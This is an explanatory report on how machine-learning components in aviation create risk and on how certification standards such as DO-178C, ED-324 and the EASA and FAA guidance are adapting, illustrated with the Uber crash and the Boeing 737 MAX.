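# Technical sources of risk from machine learning in aviation

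## What changes when an aircraft function is learned from data

Avionics are the electronic systems of an aircraft. They include its instruments, radios, navigation computers, warning systems and, on most modern airliners, the computers that move the control surfaces. People write conventional avionics software from explicit requirements, and an engineer can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves. In machine learning, developers instead choose a mathematical form with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers from examples. A machine-learning component is a part of a system whose behaviour depends on parameters set this way. It is usually a neural network, which passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear step.

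Machine learning is attractive in aviation mostly for tasks that are hard to write rules for. Nobody has managed to define, as conditions on pixels, what a small aeroplane looks like against broken cloud, but a network can learn to find one from labelled photographs. The trained network contains no readable rules either, which is a problem for an industry that establishes safety largely by checking equipment against its requirements.

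### One small function, built twice

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes a function small enough to follow from end to end. Several aircraft systems may share one computer, whose sockets feed lamps, sensors and motors, and a wiring mistake can connect the wrong device to a socket. The paper's system, ADIMA, identifies the device on each socket at start-up without extra hardware. The researchers tested it with coloured LEDs, whose curve of voltage against current differs by colour.

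A conventional version would begin with the requirement that the system shall identify each known LED colour. Engineers would break this down until a programmer could implement each part directly. In an example with invented but realistic figures, a reading between 1.8 and 2.2 volts at ten milliamps means red, one between 2.8 and 3.4 volts means blue, and for any other reading the system leaves the socket off and sends maintenance staff a message. The code needs only a few comparisons. Testers try values inside each band, on its edges and outside it, and confirm that the tests have run every branch of the code. If the system identifies a blue lamp as red, somebody can trace the error to a line of code that does not meet its requirement, or show that the code meets the requirement and the requirement is wrong.

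The learned version starts with measurements. Engineers record the whole curve for many lamps in a laboratory and attach the right colour to each curve as its label. Learning from labelled examples is supervised learning. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes the procedure in its 2024 guidance on machine learning: a cost function measures the gap between the model's output and the label, and the learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to close it. Write *x* for a curve, *y* for its label and *f*(*x*; θ) for the output of a model with parameters θ. Training then looks for the θ that makes the average cost over *N* examples small:

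(1/*N*) Σ cost( *f*(*xᵢ*; θ), *yᵢ* )

Developers next test the model on curves they kept out of training. When the results satisfy them, they fix the parameters and copy the resulting frozen model to the aircraft. Each run of the frozen model on one new curve is called an inference.

ADIMA contains two networks. An autoencoder compresses a curve into a few numbers and tries to rebuild it, and the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt curve measures how much the device differs from the training examples. A classification network then assigns a probability to each LED colour, but only if that error is acceptable. The check has to come first because the classifier's last step, softmax, turns scores into probabilities that always add up to one. A classifier trained only on LED colours would therefore divide all the probability among those colours even if a motor were connected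 to the socket.

Because the learned version uses the whole curve, one bad measurement does little harm. With patience, a programmer could also write code to compare whole curves, but there is no such alternative to learning for a camera that looks for traffic. The learned version has a requirement and several thousand numbers, with nothing in between that specifies what makes a lamp red. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, made the general point that developers may be unable to describe such behaviour fully by breaking requirements down, and that nobody can separate the model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it. If every lamp in the laboratory was new and at room temperature, an old lamp in a cold cabin may give a curve that the examples never covered. This difference between the training data and the data encountered in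 use is called distribution shift, and inspecting the code would not reveal it.

### Severity, assurance levels and probability targets

How serious an error is depends on the function it affects, so safety engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and assign each failure a severity class. Luettig and colleagues explain that the class determines how improbable the failure must be per flight hour. The class also determines the assurance level, which is the rigour that regulators demand in development. The Air Current, an aviation news service, defines the levels as running from A, for potentially catastrophic effects, to E, for no safety effect. The table gives the usual targets for large aeroplanes and, in the last column, the failures that Luettig and colleagues assigned to each class in their example.

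| Severity class | Effect | Assurance level | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Example from ADIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | Power goes to some other device as if it were a lamp, with a risk of fire |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | B | 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | The emergency lighting fails altogether |
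| Major | Significant loss of margin or extra work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | A dead lamp passes as healthy |
| Minor | Slight loss of margin or extra work | D | 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | A healthy lamp counts as broken, and mechanics replace it early |
| No safety effect | None | E | None | A lamp gets the wrong colour |

The figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is based on fairly rough estimates. Regulators began with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million hours and attributed about a tenth of those to aircraft systems, which leaves one per ten million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aeroplane has around a hundred failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour. The target applies to each failure condition, not to the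 whole aircraft. A thousand airliners each flying 4,000 hours a year would need 250 years to accumulate a billion hours, so engineers cannot observe such rates and instead calculate them from the reliability of parts and from redundancy.

This arithmetic is hard to apply to software, because a program gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions arise, whereas a pump wears out at a random time. The industry therefore assigns software an assurance level instead of a failure rate. The worse the possible outcome, the more evidence the developer has to produce.

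The level a learned function needs depends on what it controls. With the same networks, ADIMA would need level D to run cabin lighting and level A to run emergency lighting. In its 2024 guidance, EASA said it would at first accept no supervised learning at levels A or B, because operating experience was limited and methods for meeting the hardest objectives did not yet exist. It would accept unsupervised learning, which works from unlabelled data, only at level D. Because an autoencoder learns without labels, ADIMA would qualify under those limits for cabin lighting but not for emergency lighting.

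### How the technology becomes a source of risk

Severity classes rank outcomes but do not explain how a technology produces them. To explain that, Carl Macrae, a risk researcher at Nottingham University Business School, distinguishes structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural sources of risk in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). Technological sources lie in a system's capabilities, constraints and affordances. Epistemic sources concern what people know or fail to know about the system.

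A capability is what a system can do and how reliably, such as naming a lamp's colour correctly in a certain share of cases. A constraint is a limit on what the system does, either inherent in the technology or added by designers, like ADIMA's error check. An affordance is a use, or a way of failing, that the design makes easy for the people around the system. For example, a maintenance screen that names each lamp's colour without showing how uncertain the result is makes it easy for a mechanic to stop looking at the lamps. In Macrae's account, these properties become risks when the system fails to perform as intended, behaves unexpectedly or becomes hard to control.

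He built the framework from one accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Its software switched her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and after each switch it could no longer use her earlier movement to predict her path. With 1.5 seconds left, she was in the car's lane and labelled "other". The software treated her as stationary, and the car altered its course only slightly. At 1.2 seconds the label changed to "bicycle" and the software registered an emergency. A built-in delay then prevented any response for one second, during which a car at the impact speed of 39 miles per hour covers about 17 metres. The alarm reached the human operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, and she braked 0.7 seconds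 after impact.

Macrae drew five technological patterns from this sequence and its background. *Automation immaturity* means that a system regularly meets situations beyond its capabilities. According to press reports he cites, Uber's cars drove only one to three miles between disengagements, when self-driving stops and a person takes over, in the three weeks before the crash. *Hazard masking* occurs when a technical feature hides a danger or makes it ambiguous. Here, the lost movement history masked the hazard, as did a design that never assigned the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian outside a marked crossing.

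The remaining patterns concern choices about the whole car. *Capability constraints* means limiting a safety function for the sake of some other quality. Uber's software could not apply emergency braking once a collision was imminent. This restriction reduced sudden stops and reportedly came with a target of at most one "bad experience" per ride. *Sensitivity smoothing* means weakening warnings or responses to make a system behave less jerkily, as the one-second delay did. *Autonomy reliance* means depending on the autonomous system for protection while leaving out simpler equipment that could back it up. The Volvo fitted with Uber's sensors had its own emergency braking, which was inactive whenever the car drove itself. It would probably have prevented a fatal collision if it had been on.

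Only part of this case is about machine learning. Unstable labels are a typical fault of a learned classifier, but engineers chose the delay, the braking restriction and the disconnection of the Volvo system, and they could have made the same choices with hand-written perception software. Those choices are still connected to the immature component, because frequent braking for obstacles that aren't there gives designers a reason to limit the braking. This connection is the case's most useful lesson for aviation, because it draws attention to whatever engineers build around a network to make it tolerable in service.

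The case has limits as a model for aircraft. Uber was testing on public streets with no safety management system and little regulatory oversight, unlike an aircraft certification project. Macrae worked from 48 public documents, some of them news reports that relied on unnamed company sources, and he calls the framework provisional. He also gives no procedure for applying it. Winter, Downer and colleagues (2024), in *Applying the “SOTEC” framework of sociotechnical risk analysis*, had to devise their own when they tried it on a swarm of cloakroom robots.

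### What aviation specialists expect to go wrong

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, applied the framework to aviation. They interviewed ten specialists in aviation safety, AI or both for about an hour each, sorted the answers under Macrae's five headings, and identified eleven risks. The one structural risk is the faster pace of change. The two organisational risks are unclear responsibility for bad decisions and changing jobs for pilots and controllers. Four risks concern knowledge, including the scarcity of data on emergencies and the difficulty of tracing causes after an accident. Two are cultural, including the assumption that people work the way procedures prescribe, and the remaining two are technical.

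Difficulty of certification is the more serious of the two technical risks, and the interviewees disagreed about it. One worried that regulators now certify fixed logic, while a learning system may be different in five years. Another pointed out that every round of training can introduce hazards that earlier versions did not have. A regulator was less worried and compared a network to a light bulb, a part with known characteristics that the aircraft's designer either can or cannot fit into the safety requirements. The comparison is strained because bulbs fail at random, while a network repeats its errors when it receives the same kind of input. A fourth interviewee doubted that it makes sense to certify a system in advance when it is designed to evolve.

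The other technical risk has the heading "AI is not Human". The regulator argued that people attribute human qualities to the software, when it is an engineering component whose performance an authority ought to be able to verify. The hard part is explaining functions that do not lend themselves to traditional explanations. This risk concerns people's expectations more than the technology itself. It belongs under technology mainly because when a system imitates human judgement, people can easily assume it has the rest of a human's abilities. Hayes and Skogstad place the shortage of data on emergencies under knowledge, but it is at least as technical.

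Ten interviews can show that informed people hold a concern, but not how common it is or how often the feared failure happens. Eight of the ten interviewees worked in Europe and five in the public sector, and Hayes and Skogstad acknowledge that the sample is too small to compare disciplines or jurisdictions. They merged answers about manufacturing, flying and air traffic control, three fields with different approaches to safety, and wrote little about back-office uses.

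They also did not compare the eleven risks with the record of earlier automation, though they say the comparison is worth making and point to the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Engineers had written that software from unsafe requirements, without using machine learning.

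### Learned before flight, or learning in flight

Hayes and Skogstad also wrote that machine learning "is banned during in flight operations". They explain that AI software on board has fixed contents, and that developers can use data gathered in flight to update it only through further development and recertification. The rule therefore excludes a model whose parameters change in the air, but not one that was trained beforehand and stays frozen while it makes inferences from a camera throughout the flight.

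EASA has reported that it already applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements an authority writes for features its existing rules don't cover. According to The Air Current, the first certification efforts concentrate on frozen models. On suitable hardware these are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output, as with conventional code. Engineers can therefore reproduce a fault once they have found it, but determinism gives no assurance about how the model will behave on untested inputs.

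This distinction settles part of the interviewees' disagreement. The objection to certifying an evolving system applies to models that learn in flight but hardly applies to frozen ones. The warning about new hazards after each round of training still applies to frozen models, because developers retrain them on the ground as operational data come in. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that retraining can improve performance and still raise new certification questions.

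### Who decides, and where learned functions stand in late 2026

Besides its severity, regulators look at how much authority a learned function has. EASA sorts applications into levels by the division of work between system and person:

- At Level 1 the system assists. It may enrich what the person perceives (1A) or support the choice of a decision or action (1B), but the person decides and carries out every action.
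- At Level 2 the system can also select and carry out actions automatically, under a person who oversees it fully, can override it at any time and remains accountable. In cooperation (2A) it helps with the person's own goal; in collaboration (2B) the two work jointly towards a shared one.
- At Level 3 the system has full authority to decide and act, with a person monitoring remotely (3A) or with nobody involved (3B).

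EASA's 2026 conference paper adds a Level 0 for systems that automatically gather and analyse information but have no direct user and no link to a decision. AI levels and assurance levels measure different things, so a Level 1 system that advises a pilot can still need a high assurance level if following wrong advice could lose the aircraft. EASA (2026) extended its proposed guidance to Level 3 only in June, along with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error in an environment that rewards or penalises its actions.

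Most learned functions for use in flight have yet to be approved in late 2026. Luettig and colleagues wrote in 2024 that commercial aircraft carried no AI components, even in their entertainment systems. The best-known candidate is PilotEye, a camera system from the Swiss company Daedalean and the American manufacturer Avidyne. It points out other aircraft to the pilot, which makes it Level 1 in EASA's terms, and can detect a small Cessna at two miles, according to Aerospace Testing International. AIN (2025) reported that its developers were aiming for assurance level C, had completed two of four regulatory audits and expected certification by the end of that year. In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI product for civil aviation. EASA's paper of September 2026 lists assistance to aircrew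 among the uses that people are exploring. That same month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described a Spanish system, discussed at an EASA conference, that helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty. EASA had not yet replied to comments on its first proposed AI rules.

On the ground, developers face fewer of these barriers. Neural networks have analysed engine data, and EASA names predictive maintenance, assistance to air traffic controllers and the analysis of safety data as areas of active work. Its test cases for the 2024 guidance include predicting how fast aircraft will climb and descend, scheduling inspections for corrosion, and finding damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images. Although a network that inspects these images is used only on the ground, an aircraft can fly with a crack that it misses.

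## How avionics software is assured, and what a trained network lacks

Regulators approve avionics software on the basis of a documented chain from a possible accident down to single lines of code. Four industry standards describe most of this chain. ARP4754 covers the development of aircraft systems, ARP4761 their safety analysis, DO-178C the software and DO-254 the electronic hardware. EASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both accept DO-178C as the way to show that airborne software meets their rules, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The paper, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, points out that these standards assume that people specify a system's behaviour explicitly, an assumption that a trained network breaks.

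### From a hazard to a tested line of code

The lamp controller from the previous section shows how the chain works when engineers write the function by hand. The details below are again invented.

1. Safety engineers ask how each function could fail and how bad the result would be. The worst failure here is powering some other device by mistake, which calls for level A.
2. Designers turn the hazard into a system requirement: the controller shall keep a socket off unless it has identified a known lamp. They also check that this is the right thing to require, a step called validation.
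3. Software engineers break the requirement down. High-level requirements describe what the software does with its inputs, and low-level requirements give the voltage bands and time limits that a programmer turns into code.
4. Programmers write the code, and reviewers trace it in both directions. Each requirement must lead to some code, and each piece of code must lead back to a requirement.
5. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, not from the code.
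6. A tool records which parts of the code ran during those tests. This measure is structural coverage. If some code never ran, engineers have to find out why. Perhaps a test or a requirement is missing, or the code serves no purpose, or someone deliberately switched it off for this aircraft.

The work grows with the assurance level. DO-178C sets 26 objectives at level D, 62 at level C, 69 at level B and 71 at level A. Level D requires neither structural coverage nor a check of the code against low-level requirements. At level C the tests must run every statement, and at level B they must also exercise both outcomes of every decision. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

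### Four tests for a decision, and almost none for a network

Suppose the controller powers a socket when the decision "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that the voltage lies in a known band, B that the reading has stayed steady, and C that a mechanic has confirmed the lamp by hand. Three conditions have eight combinations. MC/DC does not require all eight, but it does require evidence that each condition can change the outcome while the other two stay the same. Four tests provide it:

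| Test | A: in a known band | B: steady | C: confirmed by hand | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests of this kind.

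The extra effort catches real mistakes. If the programmer typed "or" in place of "and", the code would read "(A or B) or C". Level B requires only one true outcome and one false one, so test 1 and a test with all three conditions false would satisfy it. The faulty code would pass both of those tests but fail test 2, where it would power a motor whose voltage is steady but outside every lamp's band.

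Now take a network of 300 neurons of the most common kind. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on only if it is positive:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

A neuron is therefore either on or off for any input. The program that runs the network is a short loop that computes this sum 300 times, with a single branch for the comparison with zero. One input that turns some neurons on and leaves others off exercises both sides of the branch, which is why Bezzecchi and colleagues write that one test case can give 100% coverage. If a programmer wrote a separate branch for each neuron, the tests would have to turn every neuron on at least once and off at least once, but a few inputs could still be enough. MC/DC requires no further tests, because each decision contains only one condition.

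Those few inputs have tested very little of what the network can do. The network reduces to a different linear formula for each pattern of on and off neurons. With 300 neurons there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, though many of them can never occur. If all 300 neurons sit in one layer and receive the same five inputs, geometry limits the number that can occur to just under 20 billion.

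A conventional program with 300 independent branches also has up to 2³⁰⁰ paths, and DO-178C has never required testing them all, so the number alone does not distinguish networks from ordinary programs. But each branch in a conventional program exists because somebody wrote and reviewed a requirement for it. Testing the branch checks whether the program does what was intended, and if the branch never runs, an engineer can find out why. A network can respond to an image feature that nobody meant it to use without any unused part to reveal the problem, because every neuron may have been active during testing. For some networks, mathematical proofs can cover whole regions of inputs at once, but coverage measurements cannot.

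### Where the chain breaks

Two standards bodies, SAE International and the European organisation EUROCAE, set up a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, is a gap analysis of why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for such systems. The committee later summarised the gap in a presentation to the FAA, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The gap lies mainly in the detailed design, which people write in one case and a training procedure produces in the other. Set against the six steps above, it looks like this:

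| Link | Conventional software | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft hazard | Engineers classify each failure | The same |
| System requirement | A stated behaviour | The same, with stated operating conditions and usually a permitted error rate |
| Low-level requirement | Enough detail to write the code | No equivalent; training examples take its place |
| Code | Traceable line by line | The arithmetic is traceable, but the parameters are not |
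| Tests | A requirement fixes the right result of each test | A sample of cases, in which some wrong results are acceptable |
| Structural coverage | Exposes untested or unintended code | Reaches 100% almost at once and exposes little |

The upper links still hold for a trained network because they concern the aircraft, not how engineers built the function. Engineers can write a requirement that a camera system shall find a small aeroplane at two miles, but nobody can derive the value of an individual network parameter from it.

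When conventional code fails a test, it has a defect, and an engineer repairs the code or corrects the requirement, but a network that misses two aeroplanes in a hundred may still meet its requirement. In their presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct or incorrect, and they also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds. Together, these positions change the meaning of "correct" from right every time the inputs are valid to wrong no more often than somebody has decided to accept.

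### Learning assurance

The main proposal for replacing the missing links is learning assurance. EASA worked on it with Daedalean, one of PilotEye's developers, in two projects. The first produced a 104-page report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, in March 2020, and the second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. EASA now defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance. It must also generalise (perform well on new inputs) and be robust (continue to perform well despite small disturbances).

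Much of the evidence concerns data and training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to define quality requirements for their data, such as complete coverage and correct labels, and to check the data against them. It also expects them to test the model on independent data, quantify how well its results should carry over to new inputs, and keep records that link each version of the model to the data and training run that produced it. These records restore some traceability, but it is weaker than what DO-178C provides, because an auditor can find out which photographs a model was trained on but not which one caused a particular error, such as mistaking a hangar roof for a runway.

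EASA also asks for explainability, and the explanation required depends on the audience. Engineers and auditors need enough insight to justify the model's behaviour and trace faults. Pilots need to know what an output is based on soon enough to use that information. For a vision system, engineers might produce a heatmap of the parts of an image that most influenced the result, but the heatmap doesn't establish that the model used the right feature in those parts. Where developers cannot gain full insight into the model, EASA expects additional safety measures.

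### The development cycle in ED-324

The joint committee is turning these ideas into a standard, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. The draft defines a machine learning constituent as one or more models together with the processing of their inputs and outputs, and developers assure it as a single unit. For a camera system, the constituent might include the code that crops and resizes each frame as well as the network, because a mistake in that code could make the output wrong even if the model is good.

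Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm descends from system requirements to code, and the right arm climbs back through tests of larger and larger assemblies. ED-324 inserts another V for the learned part, which turns the drawing into a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the work in roughly this order:

1. The system's designers assign requirements to the constituent and define its architecture.
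2. Developers collect and prepare data and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They build, train and tune the model.
4. They check that the requirements were right, and that the data sets, the processing and the trained model all meet them.
5. They implement the model in software or hardware under DO-178C and DO-254, which remain as they are.
6. They confirm, with the parts assembled, that the installed model has kept the performance of the trained one.

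The final check must take place after the software and hardware are assembled, because testing them separately cannot show whether the installed network still matches the one that was trained. DO-178C can establish that the code multiplies and adds correctly, but whether the network's weights are right has to be established in the learning V.

The first issue of the standard will cover only supervised learning with frozen models. Developers must still carry out the usual hazard assessment first, and they cannot use the standard if the assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on guidance for those levels. The industry therefore has no agreed substitute for coverage and traceability at the levels where DO-178C requires the most of both. The draft also leaves out information security and human factors, which separate subgroups are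 studying.

The FAA has a more basic reservation. It took part in the committee's work but worries that the draft concentrates on how developers work and too little on the model they end up with. In meetings with industry it has described six characteristics for which applicants should set requirements and supply evidence:

- how closely the model's outputs match the expected outputs in the data;
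- how the model behaves inside its operational design domain, the stated set of conditions in which it is meant to work, and how it behaves outside;
- the error to expect when the model is in use;
- the statistical confidence in its outputs;
- how far an output moves when the input changes slightly;
- whether the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

The FAA's reservation is partly justified. DO-178C also relies heavily on process, but its process produces requirements and code that a sceptical outsider can read. Even an impeccable training process produces a list of numbers that an outsider cannot read in the same way. Measurements of the finished model fill part of this gap, but they are only as good as the data used to make them, so the FAA's approach, too, needs controls on data collection.

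### A cruise-level adviser at level D

The best evidence that existing methods can be extended to a learned function comes from Collins Aerospace. Its Recommended Cruise Level function suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot, who is free to ignore it. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that would need much more computing. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could concentrate on the new kinds of evidence.

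Collins began with a paper describing the network's design and operating conditions, the origin and preparation of its training data, and the results of testing the trained model against its requirements. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, a document that settles how one applicant will deal with a novel feature under the existing rules. The method applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for particular types of equipment. The requirements were not relaxed for the network, even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

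Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that developers can certify such algorithms under existing processes if they supply enough supporting data. Darren Cofer, one of the three, works for Collins, but the agreement with the FAA is documented. It is less certain how far the agreement carries over to other functions. Agreement on a method comes before approval of a product, and level D does not require low-level verification or structural coverage, the links that a network cannot supply. The task was also unusually easy to check, because engineers can use a conventional algorithm to calculate a reference answer for any combination of inputs. They could not do this for photographs of a runway, because no known formula gives the right answer for every possible image.

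### When correct code is lethal

The assurance process for conventional software can fail badly, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows, so it would be unfair to judge networks against an ideal version of conventional software.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To compensate, Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, and again on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, then pushed it down again after the pilots raised it. The two crashes killed 346 people.

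MCAS did what its designers had specified. The error was in the hazard assessment, near the top of the chain. Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within seconds. Its tests of that assumption left out the other warnings that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. The rules for large airliners forbid a design in which any single failure can cause a catastrophe, so MCAS could not have depended on one sensor if Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic. During development, Boeing had also increased how far each activation could move the stabiliser, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Hayes and Skogstad see the crashes as an example of what happens when people underestimate the scale of a change and fail to review it properly.

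Structural coverage would not have found this error, because a full set of MC/DC tests would have confirmed that the code moved the stabiliser exactly when the requirements called for it. DO-178C largely takes system-level requirements as given, and validation under ARP4754 and ARP4761 has to ensure that they are right.

The case weakens any claim that traceable software is safe. It does little to support the argument for networks, because a learned function would go through the same hazard assessment, where a team could just as wrongly assume that pilots would catch a bad output within three seconds. The learned function also adds uncertainty about whether the model meets even a good requirement.

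The two technologies also differ in how engineers can correct them after an accident. Once investigators understood MCAS, engineers could rewrite it. The version that returned to service in late 2020 compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can never move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the control column. With a frozen model, if the aircraft recorded the inputs, engineers can replay them, reproduce the error and train the model on similar cases. One of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees was therefore too pessimistic about such models in thinking it almost impossible, with AI, to work back from an undesirable outcome to the change that would eliminate it. But engineers have no faulty rule to delete, and retraining can alter the model's answers in situations unrelated to the accident.

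### Does it make sense to certify a network?

Most of Hayes and Skogstad's interviewees thought that some form of certification would remain possible. One suggested constraining an AI system's outputs to stay within the performance that engineers expect. The interviewee who doubted that it makes sense to certify an evolving system in advance also criticized certification in general. This person called it a "social hypocrisy" that everybody acts as though a certified aircraft and a crew that follows procedures must be safe, when certificates and procedures account for only a limited number of situations.

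The MAX gives this complaint some support. Regulators had certified the aircraft, and its safety case depended on crews reacting as the designers imagined. Hayes and Skogstad also draw on John Downer, who attributes the reliability of airliners to vast numbers of flight hours and designs that change slowly. If Downer is right, much of the evidence that an airliner is safe comes after certification, from years of service with nearly the same design.

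The sceptic's objection also applies to frozen models if they are replaced often. An interviewee described how manufacturers spend five years researching and testing a component, certify it, and then leave it alone unless something goes badly wrong. The interviewee also feared that new versions of AI products would arrive before anyone had assessed the old ones in service. A model that is frozen in flight but replaced every two months never builds up the service record that Downer considers decisive.

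No conventional certificate covers every situation, so the argument against certifying networks goes too far if it demands that. Certification can require a statement of where a network should work and evidence that it does, and make somebody answerable for both. In the Collins case, a regulator and a manufacturer agreed on such evidence for a function whose errors would have minor consequences. At levels A and B, the sceptics have the stronger argument for now. EASA's initial exclusion of those levels and the ceiling in ED-324 both amount to an admission that nobody yet knows what evidence would be enough.

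Level C is the most difficult case. Regulators could restore stable designs by allowing updates only rarely, but aircraft would then fly for longer with weaknesses that developers already knew how to reduce. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), from the University of the Witwatersrand, instead proposes a method for assuring safety throughout a system's life. This would answer part of the sceptic's objection, provided someone has time to examine each version.

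### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024, is leading to aviation rules on AI. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA expects to maintain the current level of safety. Ryan describes the specifications as general standards on assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Public comments closed in March 2026.

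The proposal does not yet adapt the rules for particular fields such as aircraft design or air traffic control. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA planned to issue a further proposal in 2026 to do this. EASA's list of public consultations, *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, did not include it in the spring, and in September Ryan still described it as forthcoming. In June the European Parliament (2026) also adopted a position that would amend the underlying law, both the AI Act and the regulation that governs EASA, to make the AI rules simpler to apply.

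EASA's technical guidance is further along than its rules. EASA published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024 and based the rulemaking on it. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 3, the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap, and took comments until 12 August. In early December its website still listed the document as "Proposed Issue 3", so Issue 2 remains the latest final version.

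ED-324 is late. A ballot of SAE's committee that ended in April 2025 brought in about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more in August and September 2025. The committee planned another ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a meeting on 7 December. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due by the end of June 2027. EASA had already worried that the standard might come too late to support its new rules.

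The FAA's 2024 roadmap, by contrast, contains principles but no detailed certification rules. The FAA intends to work within existing safety requirements, to treat AI as a tool, not a person, and to develop separate assurance methods for "learned" (frozen) and "learning" models. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it also wants to start with low-criticality functions and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It has pursued this through meetings with industry and issue papers for individual projects, such as the one for Collins.

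EASA started with general guidance and applies it to projects, while the FAA starts with projects and expects general standards to follow. A manufacturer that wants to sell the same learned function in Europe and the United States may have to prepare its evidence twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that lasting disagreement could make the technology too expensive to certify. They recommend joint pilot projects and, in the meantime, modular components that can meet the stricter authority's requirements on each point.

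## Training data, operating conditions and rare events

In a trained network, examples take the place of low-level requirements, which can make a forgotten condition harder to notice. Suppose engineers want a camera system to find runways. If they write a conventional specification and forget wet runways, a reviewer can read the list of surfaces and notice the omission. The program may also have a safe default for anything it fails to identify. If the engineers instead train a network only on photographs of dry runways, nothing in its parameters marks the omission, and the network still produces an answer for a wet runway even though nobody has decided what that answer should be.

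According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers can see that a neural network extracts informative features from images, but they struggle to determine how it defines those features and so cannot inspect it for gaps in coverage. They have to examine the training data instead, which is also difficult. Many projects reuse data collected for another purpose, without clear boundaries. With image data, it is also hard to say whether the training set covers a new image, because every image is far from every other when compared pixel by pixel.

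A gap matters more or less depending on how often the aircraft flies into it. A model's overall error rate is an average over conditions:

overall error = Σ (share of inputs in condition *k*) × (error rate in condition *k*)

A hypothetical network misses 0.1% of dry runways and 20% of wet ones. If 99% of the photographs show dry runways, the overall error is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 0.3%. An operator on a rainy coast, where half the landings are on wet runways, would see an error of about 10% from the same frozen model. Distribution shift causes this increase. A test set taken from the original flights would not reveal the problem, because it would contain the same small share of wet runways. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training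 data. If operations concentrate in conditions that the training data covers poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large.

Operating conditions can also shift away from the training data gradually after approval, as airports install new lighting or traffic patterns change. Engineers call this model drift. Conventional software can also encounter conditions its designers did not anticipate, but its behaviour in them does not depend on how many examples were collected.

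### Writing down where a component should work

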